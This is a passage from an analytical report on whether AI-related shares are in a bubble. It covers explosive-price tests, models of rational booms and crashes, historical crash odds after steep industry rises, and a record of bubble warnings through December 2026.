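1. Take a share's daily prices and estimate how each day's price depends on the previous day's, using the equation Pₜ = μ + δPₜ₋₁ + uₜ. Here μ is a constant, u is the part of the price that the equation cannot explain, and δ is the coefficient of interest. (Sarkar and Wells also include recent price changes, to allow for short-term patterns.)
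2. Check whether δ is above one. If it is below one, the price tends to return to some normal level. If it is exactly one, the price has no such tendency, and its past movements do not help to predict the next one. If it is above one, the price is explosive, meaning that rises feed further rises. With δ at 1.01, no constant and no random movements, a price of $100 would double in about 70 days.
3. Allow for chance. The estimate of δ will often be slightly above one even when the true value is exactly one, so researchers sound the alarm only above a threshold that such a price would rarely reach.
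4. Add another day of data and repeat. The date on which the result first crosses the threshold marks the start of the explosive episode, and a later fall below a second threshold marks the end.

Sarkar and Wells, two statisticians at Cornell University, set the first threshold so that a price with δ equal to one would exceed it about 10% of the time. With 1,000 days of data, the threshold is an estimated δ of roughly 1.0007. Repeating the test every day creates many chances for a false alarm, so they counted an episode only if the result stayed above the threshold for at least two months.

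Their main improvement is to allow for changes in volatility. The standard method, which Peter Phillips, Yangru Wu and Jun Yu published in 2011, assumes that the size of a share's random movements stays the same. AI shares are more volatile at some times than at others, and when volatility is high, ordinary swings can look like explosive growth. For example, the standard method detected a bubble in Nvidia between June and November 2023, which Sarkar and Wells consider a false alarm caused by high volatility.

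### What the tests found

Sarkar and Wells found no significant exuberance in the Nasdaq index between 2020 and 2026. As a check, they applied the same method to older data, and it detected the dotcom bubble, which it dated from April 1995 to September 2000. Among 12 large technology and chip companies, the clearest episodes were:

| Company | Explosive episode |
|---|---|
| Tesla | June 2020 to March 2021 |
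| Nvidia | November 2023 to September 2024 |
| TSMC | from September 2025, still under way |
| Alphabet | from October 2025, still under way |
| Micron | from October 2025, still under way |

"Still under way" means under way when the data ended in early 2026. Chip makers' shares fell around the world that summer, so some of these episodes may have ended since.

For 2022 to 2026, the older method flagged 11 of the 12 companies, all except Tesla, while the new method flagged six: Nvidia, Alphabet, TSMC, Broadcom, Palantir and Micron. Sarkar and Wells reject the older results partly because they find it implausible that nearly every company was in a bubble. That argument will not persuade someone who thinks AI shares are in a bubble. A better reason to distrust the older method is that it also flagged 10 of the 11 companies it could test for 2018 to 2020, before the AI boom began, so its later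 results provide little evidence of an AI bubble.

The result for the Nasdaq is reassuring but far from conclusive, because the method can miss bubbles. In Sarkar and Wells's tests on simulated prices that contained a bubble, it detected the start about 80% of the time when the bubble began 30% of the way through the data, and about 65% of the time when it began halfway through. Ordinary movements in most of an index's companies can also mask explosive prices in a few.

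The results for individual companies are less certain than the phrase "ongoing bubble" suggests. Micron was the only company whose 95% confidence interval for δ lay entirely above one. For most of the others, including Alphabet and TSMC, the data were also compatible with an ordinary, non-explosive price. Sarkar and Wells also give two date ranges for Nvidia's episode, November 2023 to September 2024 in one part of their paper and January to August 2024 in another.

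They call the end of an episode a "collapse", even if the price doesn't crash. By their figures, Nvidia's share price reached $147 in November 2024, after its supposed collapse, and the company was worth $4.49 trillion in March 2026. The explosive growth had stopped, but people who kept their shares did very well.

### Why an explosive price may be justified

The test uses only prices, so it cannot detect whether profits are rising just as fast. A price that rose smoothly by 0.07% a day, the test's threshold for 1,000 days of data, would gain about 19% in a year. A company whose profits grew by 30% a year could therefore be classed as explosive even if its price-earnings ratio never changed. Wang and Chen also warn that explosive prices can reflect explosive fundamentals, especially in young technologies. Nvidia's profit doubled in the year to October 2026, and a share price that doubled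 with it would be explosive but would leave the price-earnings ratio unchanged.

Prices can also accelerate while profits stay the same, if investors gradually become more optimistic for good reasons. At a required return of 8%, each one-point increase in expected growth raises a share's value by a larger percentage than the last. Going from 4% to 5% raises the value by a third, going from 5% to 6% raises it by half, and going from 6% to 7% doubles it. Something like this may have happened to Micron, as investors stopped seeing its memory chips as an ordinary product with good and bad years and began to see them as a scarce component of AI computers. They may be wrong about how long the scarcity will last, but we can't tell that from the shape of the price rise.

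Wang and Chen suggest applying the test to the price-to-sales ratio, or to the gap between the price and an estimate of fundamental value. Either would remove false alarms caused by fast-growing sales, but using the gap brings back the problem of choosing a model of fundamental value.

Wang and Chen also discuss methods that look for prices rising faster than exponentially, with swings that become more frequent as a critical date approaches. Some recent versions add a measure of hype from news and social media. They warn that the results can change with the period chosen and that models trained on past bubbles may not work for AI.

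The start of an explosive episode is a poor estimate of when shares became overvalued, as the dotcom bubble shows. Sarkar and Wells date its start to April 1995, but even at its post-crash low in October 2002, the Nasdaq index was higher than it had been in April 1995. People who bought at the start had not overpaid by that standard, though those who bought in early 2000 lost most of their money.

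### How rational prices can rise and then fall

In 2009 Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi published a model in which shares in new-technology firms boom and then crash even though investors make no mistakes.

First, uncertainty about growth can make a share more valuable. Suppose a share will pay $1 next year and the required return is 8%. If its payments are certain to grow by 4% a year forever, it is worth $25. If the growth rate is equally likely to be 2% or 6%, the share is worth either $16.67 or $50, which is $33.33 on average. The average growth rate is still 4%, but the higher rate adds $25 to the share's value, while the lower rate removes only $8.33.

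The second ingredient is a change in the kind of risk. While only a few firms use a new technology, its failure would hurt their shareholders but hardly anyone else. Investors can protect themselves by owning many other shares, so they do not require a much higher return. Once the whole economy depends on the technology, its failure would hurt nearly every company at once. Investors can no longer diversify the risk away, so they require a higher return, which lowers share prices.

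Continuing the example, suppose good news raises the chance of 6% growth from 50% to 75%, and the technology then spreads so widely that the required return rises from 8% to 10%:

| Stage | Chance of 6% growth | Required return | Value of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiment | 50% | 8% | $33.33 |
| Good news about the technology | 75% | 8% | $41.67 |
| Technology spreads through the economy | 75% | 10% | $21.88 |

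The share loses almost half its value between the second stage and the third, although the technology is succeeding and every price is correct. But if success also doubled next year's payment to $2, the share would be worth $43.75 and there would be no crash. Whether the price falls depends on whether profits grow enough to offset the higher required return.

Andersson and colleagues at the ECB applied this model to AI in August 2026, when CAPE was close to its historical peak. They argued that a correction was likely whether or not current prices were rational. If investors are rational, the model predicts that prices will probably fall as the risk spreads. If investors are overconfident, prices will fall when their confidence fades, perhaps by even more. They pointed to earlier booms in railways, electricity, radio and the internet, which all ended in sharp falls even though the technologies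 succeeded.

Their argument is good evidence that a future crash would not prove today's investors foolish, but much weaker evidence that shares are overvalued now. If prices are rational, a chance of large gains must balance a likely fall, or nobody would hold the shares. For example, a share with a 60% chance of falling by 20% and a 40% chance of rising by 50% has an expected return of 8%, so its price can be fair even though it is more likely to fall than rise.

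The prediction would also be hard to prove wrong. Andersson and colleagues say that nobody can know in advance when the correction will come, that prices may rise much further first, and that they could still be higher than today's after it. Someone who sold in August 2026 because of this argument might be right about the correction and still end up with less money than if they had kept their shares.

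It is also unclear how far AI has moved through the stages of the model. AI-related firms make up nearly half of the index, so index fund investors already cannot diversify away much of the risk. According to the model, investors should be demanding a high return for bearing it. But by the Federal Reserve's measure, they appear to be accepting an unusually small extra return for holding shares. The return they demand may still rise, in which case prices may fall as the model predicts. Or investors may not expect a disappointment in AI to do much harm to the wider economy. The measure is too crude to distinguish between these explanations.

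### The case that this is not a classic bubble

Tobias Adrian, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, is less inclined to see a bubble. In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (Adrian, 2026), a speech at the ECB's forum in Sintra on 30 June, he said that US shares had become less expensive by historical standards. Valuation pressures in the index were around the 95th percentile early in the year, meaning that they had been lower about 95% of the time, and were closer to the 80th by June. Share prices had adjusted somewhat, and companies had kept making more profit than analysts expected.

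This is good evidence against the view that hype alone is driving up prices. In a pure bubble, prices rise without a rise in profits, so price-to-profit ratios climb steadily. Still, a market at the 80th percentile is expensive, and profits that beat forecasts this year may not last.

Adrian also argued that investors in a bubble stop distinguishing between good and bad companies, and that in 2026 they were still telling them apart. Some chip makers' shares were very expensive, while shares in parts of the software industry had fallen sharply because AI might replace their products.

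This second argument is weaker. An investor who expects too much of AI will pay too much for chip makers and too little for the software companies that AI is supposed to destroy, so falling software shares are what we would expect if investors were too optimistic about AI. Investors in the early 1970s also distinguished sharply between the Nifty Fifty and other companies, and still paid too much for many of the Nifty Fifty. The evidence counts against a mania in which people buy anything connected with technology, but it doesn't rule out more selective overvaluation.

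Adrian's main concern was whether the profits would last. Developers of AI models may struggle to charge enough when customers can use open models instead, and competition between the leading developers may reduce their profits further. In the reverse calculation for Anthropic, halving its margin raises the growth it needs from 20% a year to 28%.

Adrian and the ECB economists disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both think high valuations can be reasonable while profits are growing quickly, and both expect trouble if profits disappoint. The ECB economists treat a correction as the usual end of a technology boom, whereas Adrian thinks it depends on what happens to profits.

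### Are bubble signs confined to some layers of the industry?

AI companies may differ too much for a single verdict on "AI shares". Wang and Chen divide the industry into layers, from chips, cloud computing and data centres to AI models and applications. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They see the strongest signs of a bubble in highly valued private model developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. The valuations of the largest chip and cloud companies have more support from actual sales and profits.

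The reverse calculations partly support this. Nvidia's price in March required its existing profits to last, while Anthropic's requires it to grow to several times its present size. But needing more growth does not by itself make Anthropic overvalued, and it is growing far faster than Nvidia. Anthropic has also published much more about its finances since Wang and Chen wrote in May 2026, when it was still private.

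The explosive-price tests give nearly the opposite result. Sarkar and Wells found no signs of explosive prices in Microsoft or Amazon, and the strongest signs among chip and memory makers, where Wang and Chen see the best support from profits. Both findings can be correct if chip makers' share prices have exploded because their profits have. But Sarkar and Wells could test only companies with publicly traded shares, which excludes the private model developers, small start-ups and data-centre projects that worry Wang and Chen most.

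Wang and Chen reviewed other people's evidence and proposed a way to combine valuations, price tests, measures of hype and estimates of whether capital spending will pay off, but they did not test their own conclusion either. Their research plan lists the idea that bubble signs are stronger in some layers of the industry than in others as a hypothesis for a later study. Dividing the industry into layers is a useful way to organise the evidence, but they have not measured how overvalued any layer is.

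Overvaluation may also be hard to confine to one layer, because companies in different layers pay one another. A chip maker's price-earnings ratio may look modest even if some of its sales ultimately come from start-ups spending investors' money. Anyone who expects those sales to last is relying on the start-ups' inflated valuations.

Shortages can have a similar effect. Wang and Chen warn that customers who fear they will not get enough chips may order more than they need. Lasting demand then looks higher than it is, until supply catches up and customers cancel the extra orders. An investor who avoided start-ups and bought only profitable chip makers could still overpay, because the profits would come partly from the boom.

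## Can any of this show that a collapse is imminent?

The evidence on pilots, concentration and valuations cannot show when AI shares will fall. The best study of past booms puts the chance of a crash within two years at about even for an industry whose shares have risen as steeply as chip makers' had by December 2025. Spread evenly over the two years, that is about a 9% chance per quarter. People who predicted an early end to the AI boom have mostly been wrong so far, although technology shares were falling again in the first week of December 2026.

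### Why informed investors may ride a bubble

We might expect professional investors to end a bubble as soon as they notice it, by selling. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, described a market in which it is rational for them to wait:

1. A new technology drives up share prices, at first for good reasons. At some point prices outgrow what the shares are worth, but nobody knows exactly when.
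2. Informed investors notice one after another. None of them knows how many others have already noticed.
3. Overoptimistic investors buy whatever a few informed investors sell, so the price crashes only when enough informed investors have sold.
4. Each informed investor therefore holds on while the price is rising and tries to sell just before the others do.

Suppose a share worth $100 sells for $130, and its price is rising by 3% a month. An investor who keeps it for another month gains $3.90 if the bubble lasts and loses $30 if it bursts. Keeping it pays on average as long as the chance of a crash that month is below about 11.5%, even for someone who is certain the share is overpriced. Once the price reaches $200, the monthly gain is $6 and the possible loss is $100, so selling is better if the chance of a crash is above 5.7%.

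Investors know the longest the bubble can last but not when it began, so they don't know when it must end. The bubble therefore does not unravel as a bubble with a known end date would.

The trigger for a crash may also be trivial. A fall in prices, or news that reveals little about profits, can set one off if informed investors all take it as a signal to sell. The August 2025 report on failing AI pilots could have been such a signal, but the index recovered within a week. Anyone forecasting the date of a crash would have to predict which story other investors will act on.

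Professional investors rode the dotcom bubble. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) examined the shareholdings that 53 hedge fund managers reported between 1998 and 2000. Expensive technology shares made up a larger proportion of the managers' holdings than of the market, and their exposure relative to the market peaked in September 1999, about six months before prices did. They tended to sell individual shares before those shares fell, and their technology holdings beat similar shares by about 4.5% a quarter. They could hardly have stopped the bubble by themselves, since they owned about $50 billion of US shares at the end of 1999, when all Nasdaq companies were worth more than $5 trillion.

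*Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (Griffin, Harris and colleagues, 2011) found that institutions sold technology shares broadly in March 2000 while individuals bought more of them, which is consistent with a crash that begins when enough professionals sell. Not all professionals got out in time. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's $8.2 billion Quantum Fund, knew that technology shares were overvalued but expected the boom to last a little longer. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said, and he resigned in April 2000.

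### What happened after 40 steep rises

*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) has the best evidence on how often booms end in crashes. The researchers searched US data from 1926 to 2014 for industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They also required a gain of at least 50% over five years, to leave out industries that were only recovering from a slump. In 21 of the 40 episodes they found, the industry crashed, meaning its shares fell by at least 40% from a high point within the next two years.

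| Episodes | Average return, next year | Average return, next two years |
|---|---|---|
| 21 that crashed | −5% | −42% |
| 19 that did not | +21% | +46% |
| All 40 | +7% | 0% |

Over two years these industries did no worse, on average, than the market as a whole, so Fama was right that a steep rise does not by itself predict unusually low returns. But their chance of a crash was 53%, compared with 14% for an industry picked at any time. The chance was higher after steeper rises. Among industries that had gained at least 50% by both measures, 20% crashed, compared with 80% of those that had gained at least 150%.

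Results from other countries were similar. Greenwood and colleagues found 107 steep rises in 31 countries, and 53 of them ended in a crash. The usual chance of a crash there was 24%, so a crash was about twice as likely after a steep rise.

Even if the 40 US episodes were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of a crash would be about 37% to 67%. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the episodes were parts of the same boom. Four industries met the threshold in 1928 and 1929, for example, and several more did during the dotcom bubble. The 21 crashes came in only about eight separate periods.

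### From two years to one quarter

If p is the chance of a crash within two years and the risk is the same in each of the eight quarters, the chance in any one quarter is:

q = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/8)

With 21 crashes in 40 episodes, q is about 9%. The same method gives the chance for other periods:

| Time ahead | Any industry | After a 100% rise | After a 150% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.6% | 3% | 6% |
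| One quarter | 2% | 9% | 18% |
| One year | 7% | 31% | 55% |
| Two years | 14% | 53% | 80% |

A steep rise therefore makes a crash in the next three months almost five times as likely, but predicting one would still be wrong about ten times out of eleven. Even after a rise of 150%, the prediction would be wrong more than four times out of five.

The risk of a crash was highest in the first three months after an industry first met the threshold, but fewer than a quarter of the 40 industries began a crash in that time. Of the 21 that crashed, nine peaked in those three months, two in the next three, and ten later, including one after 17 months.

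Investors also have little time to react to a crash. In 17 of the 21 crashes, the industry lost at least 20% in a single month. Greenwood and colleagues think such sudden falls count against the model of Pástor and Veronesi, which the ECB economists applied to AI, because the return investors require should change gradually.

### The cost of being early

In the episodes that ended in a crash, prices rose another 30% on average before they peaked. Someone who correctly predicted the crash and sold $100 of shares short when an industry met the threshold would on average have been down $30 at the peak.

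Some cases were much worse. Computer hardware shares met the threshold in March 1999 and then rose by 113%, but two years after meeting it they were 32% below their March 1999 level. A short seller who held on for those two years would have made $32 on each $100, before costs, but would first have been down $113. Precious metals shares met the threshold in December 1979, rose by 108% and then lost almost half their value. Two years after meeting the threshold, they were still 9% above their December 1979 level, so a bet against them over that period would have lost money despite the crash.

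Shares can also fall slowly after a peak. In *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon*, Klement describes research by Stolborg and Greenwood on individual shares that at least doubled in the six months before their peak. About three quarters of those that later crashed had halved within a year of the peak. The rest took longer, so even someone who knew the peak had passed could have waited more than a year for the crash.

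### Signs that helped to forecast a crash

Greenwood and colleagues compared the 21 crashes with the other 19 episodes to see what investors could have noticed beforehand. Industries that crashed tended to have:

- shares that had become more volatile, compared with other shares, over the past year;
- a rise that had accelerated, with more of the gain in the second year;
- larger gains among newer companies than among older ones;
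- more companies selling new shares;
- a more expensive stock market around them, as measured by CAPE.

Testing eleven features on 40 episodes is likely to produce some false discoveries. After a correction for this, only acceleration, the rise in volatility and the gains of newer companies still distinguished crashes from other episodes in the US data. Share issuance and CAPE did help predict returns over the next two years.

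Heavy trading, a familiar sign of a mania, was just as common in the rises that did not end in a crash as in those that did. Fast-growing sales did not distinguish the two groups either, since sales were growing quickly in nearly all the episodes. This matters for AI because the strongest argument against a bubble is that suppliers' revenue is soaring. That revenue may well justify their prices, but industries with rapidly growing sales have crashed about half the time after rises this steep.

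These signs would have helped patient investors a little. An investor who owned every industry that met the threshold, but switched to government bills when an industry was also unusually volatile, would have earned 8% over two years, compared with nothing for someone who kept all the shares. Over one year, switching made no difference. In the 2018 journal version of the study, Greenwood and colleagues add that the chance of a further 40% rise falls after very high past returns, so investors who stay in face a higher risk of a crash without better odds of another boom.

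### Do AI shares meet the threshold?

Chip makers' shares passed all three tests in December 2025, according to strategists at Ned Davis Research (ThinkAdvisor, 2025). Only nine industry groups had done so since 1991, and three of those cases were chip makers. If chip makers behave like the industries in the study, their shares had, at the time of the strategists' note, about an even chance of falling 40% by December 2027. The strategists advised clients to avoid chip shares "when the AI trade turns south", but clients would have to judge for themselves when that happens.

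The strategists also found that 29 individual companies in the index met the criteria, 18 of them in AI, including Nvidia, Broadcom and Micron. The 53% figure does not apply to single companies, because Greenwood and colleagues studied only industries with at least ten firms. One company's shares can easily double or fall by 40% for reasons that hardly affect its competitors.

Technology shares as a whole were well short of the threshold. The Nasdaq 100, which tracks large companies on that exchange, gained 130% in the three years to January 2026, while the index gained 79%, according to Fortune (2026). The Nasdaq 100 therefore led by 51 percentage points over three years, while the test requires a lead of 100 points over two years. So the study gives a reason to worry about chip makers in particular, but does not give odds for a collapse of all AI shares.

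Some of the other signs were also present. CAPE stood at 40.3 in September 2026, far above its average of 25 in the US episodes that crashed and 19 in those that did not. But it has been high for years, so it is little help in judging whether a crash would come this quarter or later.

### What the new share sales signal

Companies have a reason to sell new shares when investors are paying more than the shares are worth. A company that sells a share worth $100 for $150 gains $50 at the buyer's expense. Managers usually know the business better than buyers do, so a wave of new shares suggests insiders think prices are high. This is why Lamont became alarmed when SpaceX prepared to go public in June 2026. Anthropic's debut followed in November.

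Greenwood and colleagues measured issuance as the share of companies in an industry that had gone public or increased their number of shares by at least 5% in the past year. This share averaged 34% in the industries that crashed and 22% in those that did not. It was 48% in the software industry in March 1999. When they treated above-average issuance as a signal to sell, it flagged 13 industries, nine of which crashed, and missed the other 12 crashes.

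Two enormous stock market debuts add little to this measure. In an industry with 50 companies, one company going public adds about two percentage points, whatever its value, while the gap between the two groups was 12 points. The measure was designed to detect a rush of companies going public, as many young firms did in 1999, so a few giants could raise far more money with little effect on it.

A debut also doesn't always mean that the sellers think the price is too high. Anthropic needs money for computing and could raise it by selling shares at almost any reasonable price. AI companies have also raised a lot of money privately and by borrowing, which a count of new shares leaves out, so a low count would be less reassuring now than in 1999. The large debuts of 2026 are a reason to take the risk of overvaluation more seriously, but a dependable signal would require counting how many AI companies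 are selling shares. Even then, the companies could keep selling for years before a crash.

### The dotcom boom as a dated case

On 5 December 1996, Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, asked in a speech how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed prices too high. Many people took this as a warning about the stock market. Whether the warning proved right depends on which shares we look at:

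| Date | The index | Nasdaq composite |
|---|---|---|
| Greenspan's speech, December 1996 | 744 | 1,300 |
| Peak, March 2000 | 1,527 | 5,049 |
| Low, October 2002 | 777 | 1,114 |

The index doubled after Greenspan's speech, and even at its low it was 4% higher than on the day he spoke. The Nasdaq almost quadrupled and then fell to 14% below its level that day. An early warning about technology shares proved right after almost six years, but a warning about the whole market did not, at least by price alone.

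The warning looks better if we count what the money could have earned elsewhere. From the speech to the market's low in October 2002, safe government bills returned nearly 30%, and the index returned about 15% with dividends. Someone who sold shares in December 1996 and bought bills was therefore ahead at the low. But they had been behind for more than five years before that and were ahead for only a few months, so they gained from selling only if they bought shares again during those months.

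A later warning would have done much better. Computer software shares met Greenwood and colleagues' threshold in March 1999. They rose another 59% in 11 months, but two years after meeting the threshold they were 36% below their March 1999 level. The warning would still have come a year before the peak, compared with more than three years for the earlier one.

Lichtenberg reports that in May 2026 investors were arguing about which stage of the dot-com boom the AI boom had reached. Julian Emanuel of the investment bank Evercore ISI said the market "feels like 1999", while the fund manager Dan Niles thought it was closer to 1997. Jeff Buchbinder of LPL Financial noted that the Nasdaq 100 had gained about 140% since ChatGPT's launch, compared with 1,090% between the 1995 debut of the web browser company Netscape and the peak in March 2000. Technology shares traded at about 25 times expected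 profit, down from 58 times at that peak.

These figures are good evidence that the AI boom had been much milder. They don't show how much of it was left, because a boom can end well before it matches the largest one on record. The average length of past bubbles doesn't show this either. Michael Hartnett of Bank of America found that ten bubbles since 1900 had lasted a little over two and a half years on average, according to Fortune. Counting from the end of 2022, the AI boom had lasted that long by mid-2025, and the index has risen since.

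### Predictions since August 2025

The index closed at 7,291.60 on 4 December 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care leads the rally* (2026). We can compare this with its level when earlier warnings drew attention:

| Date | Warning | The index then | Change by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Talk of a bubble after the report on failing pilots | 6,466 | +13% |
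| December 2025 | A sell-off may mean that the AI bubble is ending | about 6,820 | +7% |
| August 2026 | ECB economists call a correction likely | 7,708 | −5% |

Investors who sold in August or December 2025 would have done better to wait, at least until now. The ECB economists' warning looks more accurate so far, but they gave no date, and a 5% fall is far too small to show whether they were right.

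By December 2025, shares in some AI companies had crashed. Edwards (2025), in *Global selloff in stocks signals AI bubble may be ending*, reported that Oracle, a software and cloud company, was down 44% from its September high and that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, was down 60% from its July high. Traders thought both had borrowed too much for data centres. Yet the index was up 16% for the year, and investors were moving money into other companies instead of leaving the stock market. A version of the index that gives every company equal weight had just reached a record.

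More warnings came in September 2026. On 14 September, Nvidia fell by more than 3% while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. In *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, Roytburg (2026) attributed this to investors separating companies that need AI spending to continue from those that could profit by cutting it. The same day, CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* quoted John Higgins of the consultancy Capital Economics, who saw "plenty of signs" of a bubble in its late stages. Three weeks later, *Investors warn of AI bubble as tech stocks reach record highs* (Rao, 2026) reported that technology shares were at record highs. Gains at AI firms had outweighed falls in finance, health care and consumer companies.

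The records did not last. *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026) reported that October was the Nasdaq composite's worst month in more than a year. Alphabet and Intel each had their worst day on record, falling by 13% and 29% respectively. Growth in Google's search advertising had slowed, partly because of its own AI answers, and Intel expected weak sales of personal computers because the AI boom had made memory chips so expensive. In both cases the spread of AI was hurting a company's older business, which is bad for its shares but is not a sign that demand for AI is falling.

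On 18 November, Minevich (2026) declared in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* that the AI gold rush "as we knew it" was over. The Nasdaq's companies lost more than $4 trillion in one week that month, but prices then partly recovered. AI shares were rising again by 1 December, when the index closed at 7,404.20, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). The technology analyst Luke Lango concluded that sellers were "running out of ammunition", but technology shares fell by 3.8% three days later.

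Optimists have also had trouble predicting timing. Lichtenberg reports that in May, Morgan Stanley's Michael Wilson raised his end-of-2026 forecast for the index to 8,000. The index would have to rise by almost 10% in less than four weeks to reach that level.

The recent falls could be the start of a collapse, but most small falls don't become large ones. Historically the index has fallen by 5% two or three times a year and by 20% about once in six years, so roughly one 5% fall in fifteen has become a 20% fall. Investors were also still moving money between industries. On 4 December, for example, health care shares rose by 1.6% while technology shares fell. A panic would probably have pulled down both.

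Rising interest rates are a more serious threat, since they reduce the value of distant profits. On 2 December the yield on ten-year US government bonds was 5.08%, and traders were almost certain that the Federal Reserve would raise its rate the following week, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). But because traders expected the rise, share prices should already have reflected most of its effect, as they should with any widely expected danger.

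Rising profit forecasts have made the market cheaper without a collapse. The index's forward price-earnings ratio was 22.2 in February 2026 and, according to Landoni and Wang, 19.0 in October.

### Twelve years of warnings from the ECB

In November 2014 the European Central Bank warned that CAPE for US shares was 60% above its long-run average. It had been higher only in 1929, 1999 and 2007, each time shortly before a severe fall. The Irish Times' *The ECB has been warning about expensive stocks since 2014* lists the warnings that followed. The bank called US valuations "somewhat stretched" in 2015, and in 2016 it said that high valuations had been "harbingers of impending large corrections". It warned again in 2018 and in every year after that, including in November 2022, just after prices had reached a major low.

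By August 2026, the index had returned 360%, including dividends, since the first warning in November 2014. $100 invested then would have grown to $460, so shares would have to fall by about 78% to erase the gain. There were serious falls in between, including one of about a third in early 2020, but the pandemic triggered that one and it did not bring prices back to their 2014 level.

This record is strong evidence against using high valuations to decide when to sell, but weaker evidence that shares are fairly priced in 2026. Companies' profits grew much faster after 2014 than before, which made the old prices look cheap in hindsight, and that may not happen again.

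### Is a warning a forecast?

People who issue such warnings reply that they are describing a risk, not predicting a date. Landoni and Wang argue that a pessimistic view of prices can be relevant even if it doesn't correctly predict "when, where or how sharply" they will adjust. The Irish Times similarly says that regulators' job is to look for things that could go wrong.

Warnings of a crash can be accurate even if no crash follows for years. Suppose a severe crash has a 10% chance of happening each year. A central bank that knows this should tell banks every year to prepare for one, and it will look wrong nine years out of ten. It would have a 28% chance of issuing these warnings for 12 years without seeing a crash. The preparations may still be worth making, because a bank that fails in a crash does far more harm than one that holds a little too much capital in a good year.

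Private investors face a different trade-off, because if they stay out of the market for 12 years, they miss most of its gains. They can still use the warning to decide how much to borrow, or how much of their savings to keep in AI shares, without guessing when a collapse will come.

The reply works less well for people who say that a bubble is "cracking" or in its "late stages", which implies that the end is near. The reply also makes some warnings impossible to refute. GMO (2026), a fund manager, holds that great innovations lead first to great bubbles and then to severe declines. On that view, if AI shares rise for another five years, the bubble is still growing, and if they fall next week, the decline has begun. A warning can be tested only if it includes a probability or a deadline.

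Capital Economics' best guess is that the AI bubble will begin to burst in 2027, and it forecasts that the index will fall that year by at least 20% from its most recent high. The chance of such a fall in an ordinary year is about one in six, so the firm will deserve some credit if it happens, though one correct forecast could still be luck. If the index doesn't fall that far in 2027, the forecast will have failed, even if a crash comes in 2028.
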